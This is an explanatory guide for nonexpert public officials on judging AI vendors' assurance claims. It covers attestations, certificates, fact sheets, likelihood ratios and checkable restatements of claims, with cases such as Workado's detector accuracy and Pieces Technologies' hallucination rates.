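# How Nonexpert Officials Can Judge AI Vendors' Assurance Claims

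## What officials are shown and what they cannot check

Governments in the United States get most of their AI systems from private companies. A city might buy a chatbot to answer residents' questions, or a school district might buy software that suggests grades, and the buyer usually cannot inspect the product's inner workings. A procurement officer, city manager, agency head or school board has to approve the contract, and few of these people have any training in machine learning or computer security. They have to rely on an assurance claim, which is a vendor's statement that its system is safe, secure, accurate or compliant, and on whatever the vendor offers to support it.

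Some officials approve a system without knowing there was a claim to judge. In 2023 the San Diego school board bought a tool that suggests grades for written work. The tool was part of a larger contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin, which the board approved unanimously and without discussion, along with more than 70 other items. According to The Markup's *California’s Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals* (2024), board members reportedly still did not know about the tool a year later, when a teacher told journalists that it saved time but sometimes gave students the wrong grade.

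### Who decides, and with what help

The main recent evidence on federal buyers is *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's auditors studied 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies (Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration) and read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. They also interviewed officials at a fifth agency, the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five reported that limited access to technical experts, such as data scientists and software engineers, made it harder to buy AI. At Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing between vendors because it lacked people who knew what the criteria should be.

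GAO chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, so they don't show how common each difficulty is across government. But the agencies that made them are some of the largest buyers in the country, and a county or school district has far fewer specialists to call on. The shortage is not new. *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (Autio, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews with 11 state and federal public servants in 2022, and listed among the risks that government employees without AI experience cannot judge the validity of AI results as well as data scientists can.

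Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, the closest look at cities. Five of the seven cities had no capacity to build AI themselves. Some employees did not know what to ask a vendor. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give residents false information. Others had good lists of questions but could not interpret the answers. A privacy specialist in a large city described asking vendors for their R-squared value, which measures how closely a model's predictions track real outcomes, and then wondering, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?"

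Standard purchasing procedures give officials little help in checking vendors' claims. One procurement specialist showed the researchers how ten evaluators had scored each bidder in an earlier technology purchase from 1 to 15 on headings such as the project plan and the project team's qualifications. An evaluator can score bidders carefully on these headings without learning whether the software works. Many AI purchases never reach a scoring committee, because employees can buy cheap tools on a purchasing card, accept free ones, or adopt a contract another government has already negotiated.

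Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through personal introductions, and the sample leans towards large cities and information technology staff. It probably makes officials in general look better informed than they are, since a school board member or small-town manager is likely to know less than a city's chief data officer. But the interviews took place during the cities' first year of writing AI rules, and some of them will have better templates by now.

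### Five kinds of support for a claim

Vendors give officials five main kinds of material. A self-report is a questionnaire, checklist or fact sheet that the vendor fills in about itself and nobody else verifies. In an attestation report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on statements by a company's management; SOC 2 is the usual one for cloud services. A certificate is a certification body's statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. An authorization is a government body's decision that a service may operate at a given level of sensitivity, as in FedRAMP, the US federal programme for cloud services. An evaluation is a test of how an AI system behaves, and the official usually receives a score.

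All but the first can involve an assessor, an outside firm or body that examines the vendor and may be called an auditor, certifier or evaluator. Much of what assessors look at is controls, which are safeguards that an organisation says it operates, such as removing a departing employee's access.

| Support | Who writes it | Who pays | What somebody examines | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
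| Self-report | The vendor | The vendor | Often nothing beyond whether the form is complete | The vendor, most securely where the contract repeats its answers |
| Attestation report | Management writes the assertion and the system description; the accountant writes the opinion | The vendor | The vendor's controls, for a stated date or period | Management for its statements; the accountant for the opinion, chiefly to the client and to professional regulators |
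| Certificate | The certification body | The vendor | For AI, usually the organisation's management system: its policies, roles and procedures | The certification body, chiefly to the accreditation board that oversees it |
| Authorization | A government official | Usually the vendor for the outside assessment, the public for the official review | The security controls of a particular service | The official who signs, for the risk to that official's own agency |
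| Evaluation result | Whoever ran the test, often the vendor | Usually the vendor | The behaviour of one version of the system on one set of test cases | The outside tester if there is one, otherwise the vendor alone |

As the payment column shows, the vendor pays for almost everything. The official who relies on the result and the residents who live with it neither choose the assessor nor give it instructions. Some rules are meant to limit this conflict of interest. India's accreditation board for certification bodies, NABCB, vets certifiers using its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). Under the checklist, a body that certifies a company against ISO/IEC 42001 may not also sell that company consulting on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. This stops a certifier from assessing its own work, but the company still pays the certifier, which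 therefore has an interest in keeping the client.

These documents mix the vendor's writing with the auditor's more than their covers suggest. ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024), a real attestation report on a British provider of managed IT services, opens with an assertion by the company's management, followed by the independent auditor's report. AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023), a model from the American accountants' professional body, also combines management's assertion and a description of the system with the auditor's opinion and the tests behind it. An official who opens such a report at random may well be reading the vendor's account of itself. An assessment's scope is the systems, versions, sites, dates and risks it covered, and the ANS report's scope is narrow. It covers controls relevant to security between August 2023 and July 2024, but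 not accuracy or the following year.

The largest gap arises because accountants, certifiers and authorizing officials mostly examine how an organisation runs its safeguards. This is true even for certificates that mention AI by name. The standard for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 defines the object of certification as an organisation's AI management system (ISO/IEC, 2025). A company can therefore have excellent procedures for managing AI and still sell a chatbot that gives wrong answers about parking rules.

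Evaluations test how a system behaves, and they are the weakest part of what officials currently receive. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the fact sheet that the GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local governments, uses to ask AI vendors to describe their systems. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test data. Agencies that cannot use such answers often rely on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a rough sign of a competent company, because no comparable scheme exists for a model's behaviour or bias. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because the systems vary so much.

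Even a good test score for a chatbot would not reveal trouble at the company behind it. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed, built by the startup AllHere. By June the district had shelved it, after spending nearly $3 million, because AllHere had laid off more than half its staff. The company later filed for bankruptcy and its founder faced fraud charges, according to Stateline's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026).

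### Why the buyer cannot simply look

An AI vendor knows far more about its system than the buyer does, and can often decline to share that knowledge. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors cited intellectual property when refusing to answer tender questions or complete a fact sheet. Some vendors would not give accuracy figures for separate demographic groups. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could try systems behind a vendor's paywall.

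Officials can sometimes avoid these problems. Stateline describes a Tennessee school district that tried a reading tool for five days in one classroom before extending the trial to half of its sixth-grade classes. A vendor's refusal to share information is also useful to an official who has the power to act on it. In one of the seven cities, a vendor told the director responsible for AI reviews that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. That answer was unacceptable under city policy, so she rejected the purchase. In other cities, reviewers lacked that authority, and purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

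Officials with the right to inspect a system may still be unable to check it. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on early warning systems that vendors control, cites research in which agencies had audit rights but could not use them because the systems were too complex and access was too restricted. Many contracts may not grant such rights at all. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 5.3% dealt with transparency, a category that includes audit rights and reporting duties.

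Other faults stay hidden even after the buyer has used the system for months or years. Economists call products like this credence goods. The standard example is a car repair, where the customer drives away in a working car but cannot tell whether it needed the new part. Many AI systems are credence goods because their mistakes look the same as their successes. If software flags a benefit claim as fraudulent, the official cannot tell whether the flag is right without investigating the claim separately.

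Michigan's unemployment agency signed a contract in 2013 for MiDAS, a system that included automated fraud detection. Kim and Kesari report that by 2015 the system had wrongly marked more than 34,000 people as fraudsters. The contract had no meaningful provision for an independent performance audit, which might have exposed the error rate early.

One city in the study by Johnson and colleagues wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still working well. The vendor supplied neither an evaluation nor advice on how to do one, so the staff had to invent their own measures. *Schools struggle to measure how much AI experiments are helping* (Gaines, 2026) reports that schools already using AI also find it hard to tell whether it is good or bad for students. When one buyer does find a fault, others may not hear of it. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) noticed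 that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. GAO found that they told the vendor but kept no record, so colleagues elsewhere using the same contract might never have heard of the problem.

### How far a document should move an estimate

An official in this position cannot establish whether the vendor's claim is true. What remains is to estimate how likely it is, and to change that estimate by the right amount when a document arrives. Probability theory has an exact rule for the amount:

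posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the official's odds that the vendor is sound before seeing the document, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. "Sound" here means that the particular claim at issue is true. Odds are another way of writing a probability, so that 3 to 1 in favour is the same as 75%. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a sound vendor would hold the document than an unsound one:

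likelihood ratio = share of sound vendors that hold it ÷ share of unsound vendors that hold it

In an invented example, 90% of sound vendors and 70% of unsound vendors hold a certain seal of approval. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.3. If an official initially thinks a vendor is equally likely to be sound or unsound (odds of 1 to 1), seeing the seal raises the odds that it is sound to about 1.3 to 1, a probability of 56%.

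Counting vendors gives the same answer. If 90 of 100 sound vendors and 70 of 100 unsound ones display the seal on their websites, then 90 of the 160 vendors with the seal, or 56%, are sound. Seeing the seal therefore raises the official's confidence that a vendor is sound from 50% to 56%. An official who started at 80% would move to 84%.

How much the seal should raise an official's confidence depends mostly on the share of unsound vendors that could get it, though a vendor would naturally advertise the 90% figure for sound vendors. If only 10% of unsound vendors could get the seal, the ratio of the two figures would be 9, and the official who started at 50% would end at 90%.

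With the same invented numbers, 10 of the 100 sound vendors lack the seal, compared with 30 of the unsound ones, so a vendor without it has a 25% chance of being sound, down from 50%. A missing seal can therefore be a useful warning even when having one is almost no recommendation. But once a tender makes the seal compulsory, every bidder has it, and it no longer helps the official choose among them.

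The ratio also depends on the claim. A SOC 2 report on security might have a fairly high likelihood ratio for the claim that a vendor protects residents' data. For the claim that its chatbot answers correctly, the ratio could be close to 1, since careful and careless chatbot builders may be about equally likely to have good security. A document with a ratio of exactly 1 should not change the estimate. Officials who use security reports as a general sign of quality are assuming that security and quality go together. This may be true to some extent, but it needs evidence.

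An official will rarely have measured figures for either share, and multiplying guesses can make the result look more precise than it is, especially when several documents may have the same flaw. The formula is still useful as a reminder to ask how hard it would have been for a vendor with a false claim to get the document. An official can often find this out without understanding the technology, by asking who checked the claim, what they looked at, and how often they turn vendors down.

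## Restating a vendor's claim so that it can be checked

A vendor's claim must be one that could turn out false. Otherwise, an official can't ask how easily the vendor could have obtained a document if the claim were false. "Our system is safe and 99% accurate" is too vague to meet this requirement. Suppose a city buys the system and it gets a third of residents' questions wrong. The vendor can reply, perhaps honestly, that the 99% came from different questions or last year's version, or that half-right answers were counted as accurate.

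The official's first task is therefore to rewrite the vendor's sentence with the missing details in it. Eight details are enough for most purposes, and they fit into two sentences:

> [System and version], used for [task] on [population], scores at least [threshold] on [measure], as [tester] found on [date]. The claim is false if [result].

The population is the set of people or cases the system will deal with. Researchers have started to recommend similar wording to one another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, advises them to state that results apply to a defined context under stated conditions. The table applies the template to an invented chatbot that answers residents' questions about parking.

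| Line | What "99% accurate" leaves open | Restated claim |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Which release, with which settings and documents | CityHelp 3.2, connected to the city's current parking code |
| Use | What the system does, and whether staff check it | Answering questions about parking rules and fines, with no staff review |
| Population | Whose questions | Questions that residents sent to the parking office last year, in English and Spanish |
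| Measure | What counts as accurate | Share of answers that a parking officer marks correct and complete, with refusals counted as errors |
| Threshold | Whether the figure is good enough for this office | At least 95% in each language |
| Date | How old the result is | April 2026 |
| Tester | Who ran the test and marked the answers | The parking office, using questions the vendor had not seen |
| What would prove it false | Everything | Less than 95% in either language, or any answer telling a resident to ignore a valid fine |

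The official chose 95%, which looks less impressive than 99%, because it would still be an improvement if staff on the phone line get 90% of the same questions right. The last line partly repeats the threshold. It also names any single mistake that the office could not accept, however good the average is.

"Safe" needs separate treatment because it could mean that the chatbot never reveals one resident's records to another, or that hackers cannot alter its answers. Each meaning is a separate claim with its own eight lines, and the vendor will probably have evidence for only some of these claims.

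A product name is rarely enough for the system line. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, from TAIRC, a group that researches AI evaluation, explains that a reseller may add a filter to the model, a contractor may connect it to a document search, and the agency may add its own instructions. Any of these can change how well the system works, and so can an update that doesn't change the product's name.

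The measure line causes the most trouble, because very different systems can have the same accuracy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. A program that never flags anything is right about the 9,900 honest claims, so it is 99% accurate even though it catches no fraud. A second program catches 80 of the 100 frauds and wrongly flags 80 honest claims. It makes 100 mistakes (20 missed frauds and 80 wrong flags), so it is also 99% accurate. Specialists distinguish the two programs using recall, the share of frauds caught, and precision, the share of flags that are right. The second program has a recall of 80% and a precision of 50%. *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, the Open Contracting Partnership's guide for public buyers, warns that nonexperts sometimes confuse precision with accuracy.

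### Workado's 98.3%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI program had written a text. By October 2023 it was advertising 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

According to *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a complaint by the US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Workado had neither built nor tested the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online as the "RoBERTa-academic-detector". They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure came from their tests on academic text. They also published results for non-academic text. On a mix of human and AI writing,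 the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

In the template, the claim that Workado had evidence for reads roughly as follows: the RoBERTa-academic-detector, used on academic text by people or ChatGPT, scores 98.3% on accuracy, as tested by its student developers. A buyer who filled in the population line would have seen that the test covered academic text, while Workado was selling the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing. A buyer who asked who had run the test, to fill in the tester line, and got a straight answer could also have found the students' lower figures online.

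The two lower figures also show why the choice of measure matters. Accuracy counts human and AI texts together, while the 53.2% covers AI texts alone. If the test set was half human and half AI, and both figures come from the same run, the model must have judged about 96% of the human texts correctly (the average of 96 and 53 is 74.5), and most of its errors must have been AI texts that it judged to be human. It would have been nearly worthless to a teacher who wanted to catch AI-written essays. A teacher who mainly feared accusing an innocent student would have had less to complain about, though 4 false accusations in every 100 honest essays is still a lot.

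Even the FTC blurred this distinction when it announced its proposed settlement in April 2025. It described 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint supports that comparison only for AI-written text.

The case ended in August 2025, when the FTC approved the final order 3–0. Workado may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence at the time, and it had to email customers about the settlement. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company must also post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. The order includes no fine, and no court ruled on the allegations. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) had also asked the FTC to require independent testing,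 but the announced terms do not include it.

Buyers cannot leave this work to regulators. Workado had dropped the advertisements about ten months before the FTC announced its case. Federal policy has also shifted since then. The FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI company, partly because it judged that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. It still pursues some false claims about AI, and in August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over an "Active Listening" marketing service (FTC, 2026).

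### Pieces Technologies' error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. The dispute over the software was about hallucinations, which are statements an AI system makes up.

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. A bullet point at the top of the announcement gave the rate as "<.001" without a unit, which matches 0.1% if .001 is a fraction. But the company also advertised a rate of less than 1 per 100,000, or 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A million summaries could contain almost 1,000 severe hallucinations at the August rate, but fewer than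 10 at the other rate.

The software may have improved that much, since the chief executive said in the August announcement that the error rate was "improving rapidly". Or somebody may have added a percent sign to .001. The public documents do not show which happened, but a buyer who wrote down the threshold and date of each figure would have noticed the jump and could have asked about it.

The state's investigation led to a settlement in September 2024. According to the Texas Attorney General (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time, and the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate". Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy properly and to make sure that hospital staff understood how far to rely on the products. It paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing. In a reply that Alder printed in *The HIPAA Journal*, the company said that the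 agreement did not mention the safety of its products and concerned only the reporting of hallucination rates under a severity scale. It added that the industry had no common scale.

The Attorney General's announcement gave no corrected rate, so this case is weaker evidence than Workado's that the product performed badly. Pieces also had a point about the lack of a shared scale. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, from Abridge, another company that produces clinical notes with AI, uses its own definitions. Two vendors could therefore both report a rate of "severe" or "major" errors while counting different mistakes, and a hospital would learn very little by comparing the rates.

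This makes the measure line the most revealing for Pieces. To fill it in, a buyer would have had to ask what made a hallucination severe, who decided, and how many summaries that person had read. The August announcement gives the number of summaries the software wrote but not the number anybody checked, and errors in unchecked summaries are not counted.

The system line is also unclear because Pieces credited its low rate partly to "human-in-the-loop supervision", meaning that people oversaw the output. The rate might therefore describe the software's drafts or what was left after people had corrected them. A hospital would need to know which, particularly because Pieces advertised software that drafted notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to" (quoted in Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*).

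### Claims about the organisation, the product and its use

Vendors make three kinds of claim. An organisation claim is about how the company runs itself, for example that it trains its staff in security. A product claim is about how a system performs in a test. A use claim is about how the system will perform in the official's own office, with its staff and cases, and this is the claim the official has to decide on.

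A vendor can easily present evidence for one claim as evidence for another without writing a false sentence. Pieces ended its announcement by citing its "commitment to the NIST framework", voluntary federal guidance on managing AI risks, as a sign of its focus on safety. That commitment is a fact about the company, and a hospital can't use it to work out how many summaries contain invented statements.

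Workado mistakenly presented a product claim as a use claim. It had a real test result for academic text and offered it to people who wrote advertisements. The same mistake can happen with more serious products. EPIC, citing press reports, describes a widely sold algorithm for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The vendor reported performance of 76–83%, but a later study of 27,000 patients found that it was nearer 63% and that the algorithm had missed 67% of those who developed sepsis.

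An official can often tell the three kinds of claim apart by asking what the evidence is about. "Acme holds an ISO certificate" is about the company, and "the model scored 92%" is about how a model did on somebody's test. If the evidence doesn't cover the office's own work, the vendor has not supported a use claim. A vendor usually can't support one before a trial, and a careful vendor will say so and explain why its test cases resemble the office's.

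A single accuracy figure for a broad use such as "handover notes" can hide differences between the tasks within it. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes an AI tool that hospitals in Taiwan built for the notes nurses hand over between shifts. The model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The team tightened the model's instructions and made nurses confirm every note, but still judged the risk unacceptable, so the tool now shows vital signs straight from the record. The team kept the model for extracting findings from radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

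### What a nonexpert can spot and what needs an expert

Officials don't need technical training to spot an empty line in the template, such as a percentage without the total it was taken from, a result with no date, or a score with no version number. Vendors also leave lines half-filled with vague wording, which is a common problem in fact sheets.

Comparisons take slightly more attention to check. Pieces compared its severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1% with studies in which as many as 10% of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors, which makes the software look a hundred times better than ordinary records. But the first figure is a share of summaries, while the second is a share of patients' records. Pieces had written about a million summaries for 72,000 patients, or about 14 each. If 1,000 of those summaries contained a severe hallucination, each for a different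 patient, then about 1.4% of patients were affected, and the gap shrinks from a hundredfold to about sevenfold. It may shrink further, because a hallucination rate would not normally count omissions, which can also make a summary wrong. An official who notices that the denominators differ can convert the rate with simple division.

Judging whether a measure fits the risk is harder. A senior doctor at one of Pieces' client hospitals cited the low percentage of edits that clinicians had made to the summaries as a sign of quality. Few edits could mean that the summaries were good, or that busy clinicians did not read them closely. To find out which, somebody has to compare the summaries with what happened to the patients. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* made a similar comparison for tools that write up medical consultations, with a doctor grading each summary while listening to the recording.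 Every tool made errors, and some made far more than others.

Well-known tests can have the same weakness. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviewed 52 studies of how to evaluate AI, cites research finding that many benchmarks, or standard tests, do not measure the single ability they are meant to. Officials also cannot rely on settled professional rules. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, said these were "only beginning to emerge."

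So the official needs help with the measure line, but can prepare by listing the mistakes that would do the most harm. For a hospital, one might be a summary that omits a drug allergy. The official can then ask an expert whether the vendor's number would get worse if that mistake became more common. A hallucination rate probably would not, because it counts invented details rather than omitted ones. The expert may need to be a statistician, but the most useful person is often someone the office already employs, such as a ward doctor or a parking officer, who knows what a wrong answer looks like.

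## Reading questionnaires and fact sheets that vendors fill in

An official who finds gaps in a vendor's claim will normally ask the vendor to fill them, often by sending a form. The vendor may write too little to check, or it may write something untrue. Research on AI vendors has mostly documented the first problem. The best evidence on the second comes from security forms, which buyers have used for much longer.

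### What AI vendors wrote on the GovAI FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on matters such as what a system does, what data the vendor trained it on and how well it performs. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used it. The coalition keeps completed sheets in a searchable registry, and a vendor that wants to join usually has to submit one. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, the coalition reviews the sheets mainly for completeness. A completed sheet by itself is therefore almost no evidence in a vendor's favor (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), so an official has to read the answers.

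The researchers collected 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two of the researchers scored each sheet on four topics, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 partial information and 3 specific information.

| Topic | Scores of the 39 sheets |
|---|---|
| What the system is for, and its limits | 16 scored 3, the best result on any topic |
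| How the vendor governs its AI | Most scored 1 |
| Training data | 22 scored 1, 10 scored 2 and 7 scored 3 |
| Evaluation and testing | 21 or 22 scored 1 (the paper gives both figures) and none scored 3 |

More than half of the vendors reported no performance results, even though one of the questions is about the system's current level of performance. On 18 of the 21 sheets without results, the vendor mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number for it.

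To score 3 on evaluation, a vendor had to describe its method and results, name the tester and explain when it retests. An official needs much the same details to restate a claim, and none of the 39 vendors supplied them all. One chatbot vendor reported a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, without explaining how it measured precision. That answer scored 2, but it is more useful than the score suggests because the vendor admitted missing its own target.

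Other answers gave less information. A company whose software detects objects in city streets wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Another vendor cited "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which would fit almost any recent language model. On governance, many vendors left fields blank, gave broken links or wrote that their policies were still "in progress". Several answered the performance question with a business benefit, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. Saving time could be a real advantage, but it isn't evidence that the reports are accurate.

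The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, and nobody checked whether the answers were true. The researchers also had to decide which questions matched which part of the rubric, so other reviewers might get somewhat different counts. The sample probably makes vendors in general look more open than they are, since these vendors had chosen to join a disclosure scheme. But they were mostly writing for publication, and a vendor may tell a customer in private what it would not put in a public registry.

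### Why vendors disclose so little

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total. Several of the vendors' reasons for withholding information would apply even to an honest company. One vendor complained that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that anyone, including a competitor, can use freedom of information laws to request documents sent to a government. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Many vendors also build on a model from a larger company, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and cannot describe training data they have never seen.

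Vendors also treated the sheet as an advertisement. One hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, which makes sense because customers may first learn about a product from its sheet in a public registry. Some buyers encourage this use of the sheet. A finance specialist in a small city reported caring only about how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked.

The researchers conclude that agencies should use the FactSheet to start a conversation and should not rely on it for a technical evaluation. They also advise the coalition not to certify products based on the answers alone. One vendor, for instance, wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". That is useless as an answer, but an official can reply by describing the use case and asking how the system has done in similar ones. A city privacy specialist recalled that a vendor had answered imperfectly but willingly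 once it understood that the questions were not a trap. Ravit Dotan, one of the paper's four authors, goes further in techbetter's *responsible AI procurement as a relationship, not compliance*. She advises agencies to judge a sheet by whether it is informative enough to begin a conversation, and not to expect everything at the start.

This is sensible advice for getting information out of a nervous vendor, though it rests mainly on what coalition members said had worked for them. Nobody has compared purchases that began with such conversations with those that did not. A friendly relationship can also make it harder to reject the vendor later. In a formal tender, an official may have to send the same follow-up questions to every bidder in writing. An official can still start with a conversation and set a deadline for the missing answers.

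### How often the answers are wrong

Many buyers distrust vendors' answers to security questionnaires. Security Magazine's *The value of better data in third-party risk assessments* (2021) reports research by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute in which 85% of security professionals did not believe the answers. RiskRecon sells an alternative based on technical data it collects about companies, and the same research found this data 22 times better at predicting a company's security. *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (Lee, 2025) cites unnamed reports that only 34% of specialists believe the answers. Lee wrote the article for Vanta, which also sells a replacement for questionnaires.

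The two figures don't match, and both companies gain when buyers lose faith in questionnaires. The surveys also measured opinion, and buyers may distrust a vendor that answered truthfully. Still, it is odd that buyers rely on forms they don't believe. Lee says they often treat a vendor as secure just because it returned the questionnaire.

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has better evidence, because government assessors have rechecked some suppliers' scores. Suppliers that hold sensitive but unclassified information must follow a NIST standard with 110 security requirements. They score themselves on a scale from 110, for meeting every requirement, down to −203. In its scoring rules, DoD (2020) assigns "Low" confidence to these scores because they are self-generated.

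In September 2022 Nick DelRosso, a government assessor, presented a comparison of the scores 16 suppliers had given themselves with the scores assessors gave them after reading their security plans. The suppliers' own scores averaged 56 points and the assessors' scores averaged −58, according to a summary of the talk published by the company Etactics (2022). The gap of 114 points is more than a third of the whole scale.

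Sixteen suppliers are a small group, and the summary does not explain how the assessors chose them. The comparison may also overstate the number of missing safeguards, because the assessors graded documents. A supplier could have a safeguard and still lose points if its plan merely repeated the requirement. On the other hand, reading a plan would not reveal that a safeguard it described had never been put in place.

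The department's Inspector General found similar weaknesses in five audits of 29 contractors between 2018 and 2023. In four of the audits, contractors did not enforce strong passwords or multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Bidders must attest that they meet the NIST requirements or will meet them, so a missing safeguard does not always mean that a bidder made a false statement. DoD OIG's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) also reports that contracting officials consistently had no process for checking whether contractors complied.

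Suppliers' scores have since risen, from an average self-score of −25 in 2022 to 51 in 2026, in a survey of 302 defence contractors described by MeriTalk (2026). CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned the survey. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of scored contractors who were very or extremely confident in their own score fell from 94% to 65%. In another survey that MeriTalk covered, 96% of respondents were confident that their score would hold up in a review. The difference may be partly due to wording, since "confident" is easier to agree to than "very confident". Neither survey can show how many scores are correct, so it is hard to know what the rise means.

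The department had planned to require outside assessments of some suppliers from November 2026, but in July it suspended the plan and kept the self-assessments (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, 2026). By late October a task force had outlined steps to address the programme's long-standing problems (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). Cost was one of the department's reasons for the pause. MeriTalk cites a government estimate of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment, and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. A town buying a chatbot can't ask its bidders to spend that much, so it needs a cheaper check.

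### Lies, mistakes and vague answers

A false answer may be an honest mistake. The assessors hypothesized that suppliers did not understand the requirements. DelRosso said that people often thought multifactor authentication was required only for connecting to an outside system, when it is required for any access to a network. A supplier with that belief would wrongly answer "yes" in good faith. Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, rank multifactor authentication second among the requirements that assessors most often found unmet.

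Some vendors ask customers what an unclear question means. One participant in *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of how smaller Danish companies demonstrate their security to business customers, described doing this. The study describes questionnaires as generic and aimed more at compliance than at security. A vendor with a deadline may prefer to guess what a generic question means rather than ask.

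Events in 2022 suggest that some suppliers could have given more accurate answers all along. In March the department announced that it would start checking smaller suppliers' scores. Assessors then compared scores from before and after the announcement, and found that more than 150 had dropped by over 100 points. One went from the best possible score to the worst. Some of these companies may have known that their old scores were false, while others may have read the requirements properly for the first time because they expected to be checked. The figures don't show how many companies were in each group, and some other scores rose significantly.

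Documented cases of deliberate lying are much rarer. MORSE Corp, a defence contractor, claimed a score of 104 when its actual score was −142, and it paid $4.6 million to settle the case, according to DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026). The case fell under the False Claims Act, which covers knowingly false claims, but a settlement is not a court's finding that the company lied. By October 2023, the Inspector General had supported five investigations of suspected false statements about security. There is even less evidence of lying in AI fact sheets. Kuehnert and colleagues found many vague answers but explicitly did not accuse the vendors of bad faith.

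AI tools can now draft the answers too, and vendors have good reason to use them. Lee estimates that a questionnaire takes 5 to 15 hours to complete, and that a large company may receive hundreds a month. At 10 hours each, 200 questionnaires would keep about 12 people busy full time. A language model can produce a draft from the vendor's old answers in minutes, so an official can no longer assume that somebody at the vendor spent a day on a long, fluent set of answers. Whether such drafts contain more errors than the ones people write is an open question. Some of the research on automation is meant to help the buyer instead. For example, *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2026) tests a way of finding suitable questions in a large library.

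### What a blank field means

Under one economic theory, vendors should leave almost no fields blank. Suppose that products come in five grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), in equal numbers. Sellers can reveal their grade or stay silent, but they can't lie. If buyers assume that a silent seller has an average product, a 3, the sellers of 4s and 5s will reveal their grades. The products still unrevealed are 1s, 2s and 3s, which average 2, so the sellers of 3s now do better by revealing theirs too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the sellers of 2s do the same. Only the sellers of 1s stay silent, so buyers can safely assume that a silent seller has the worst product.

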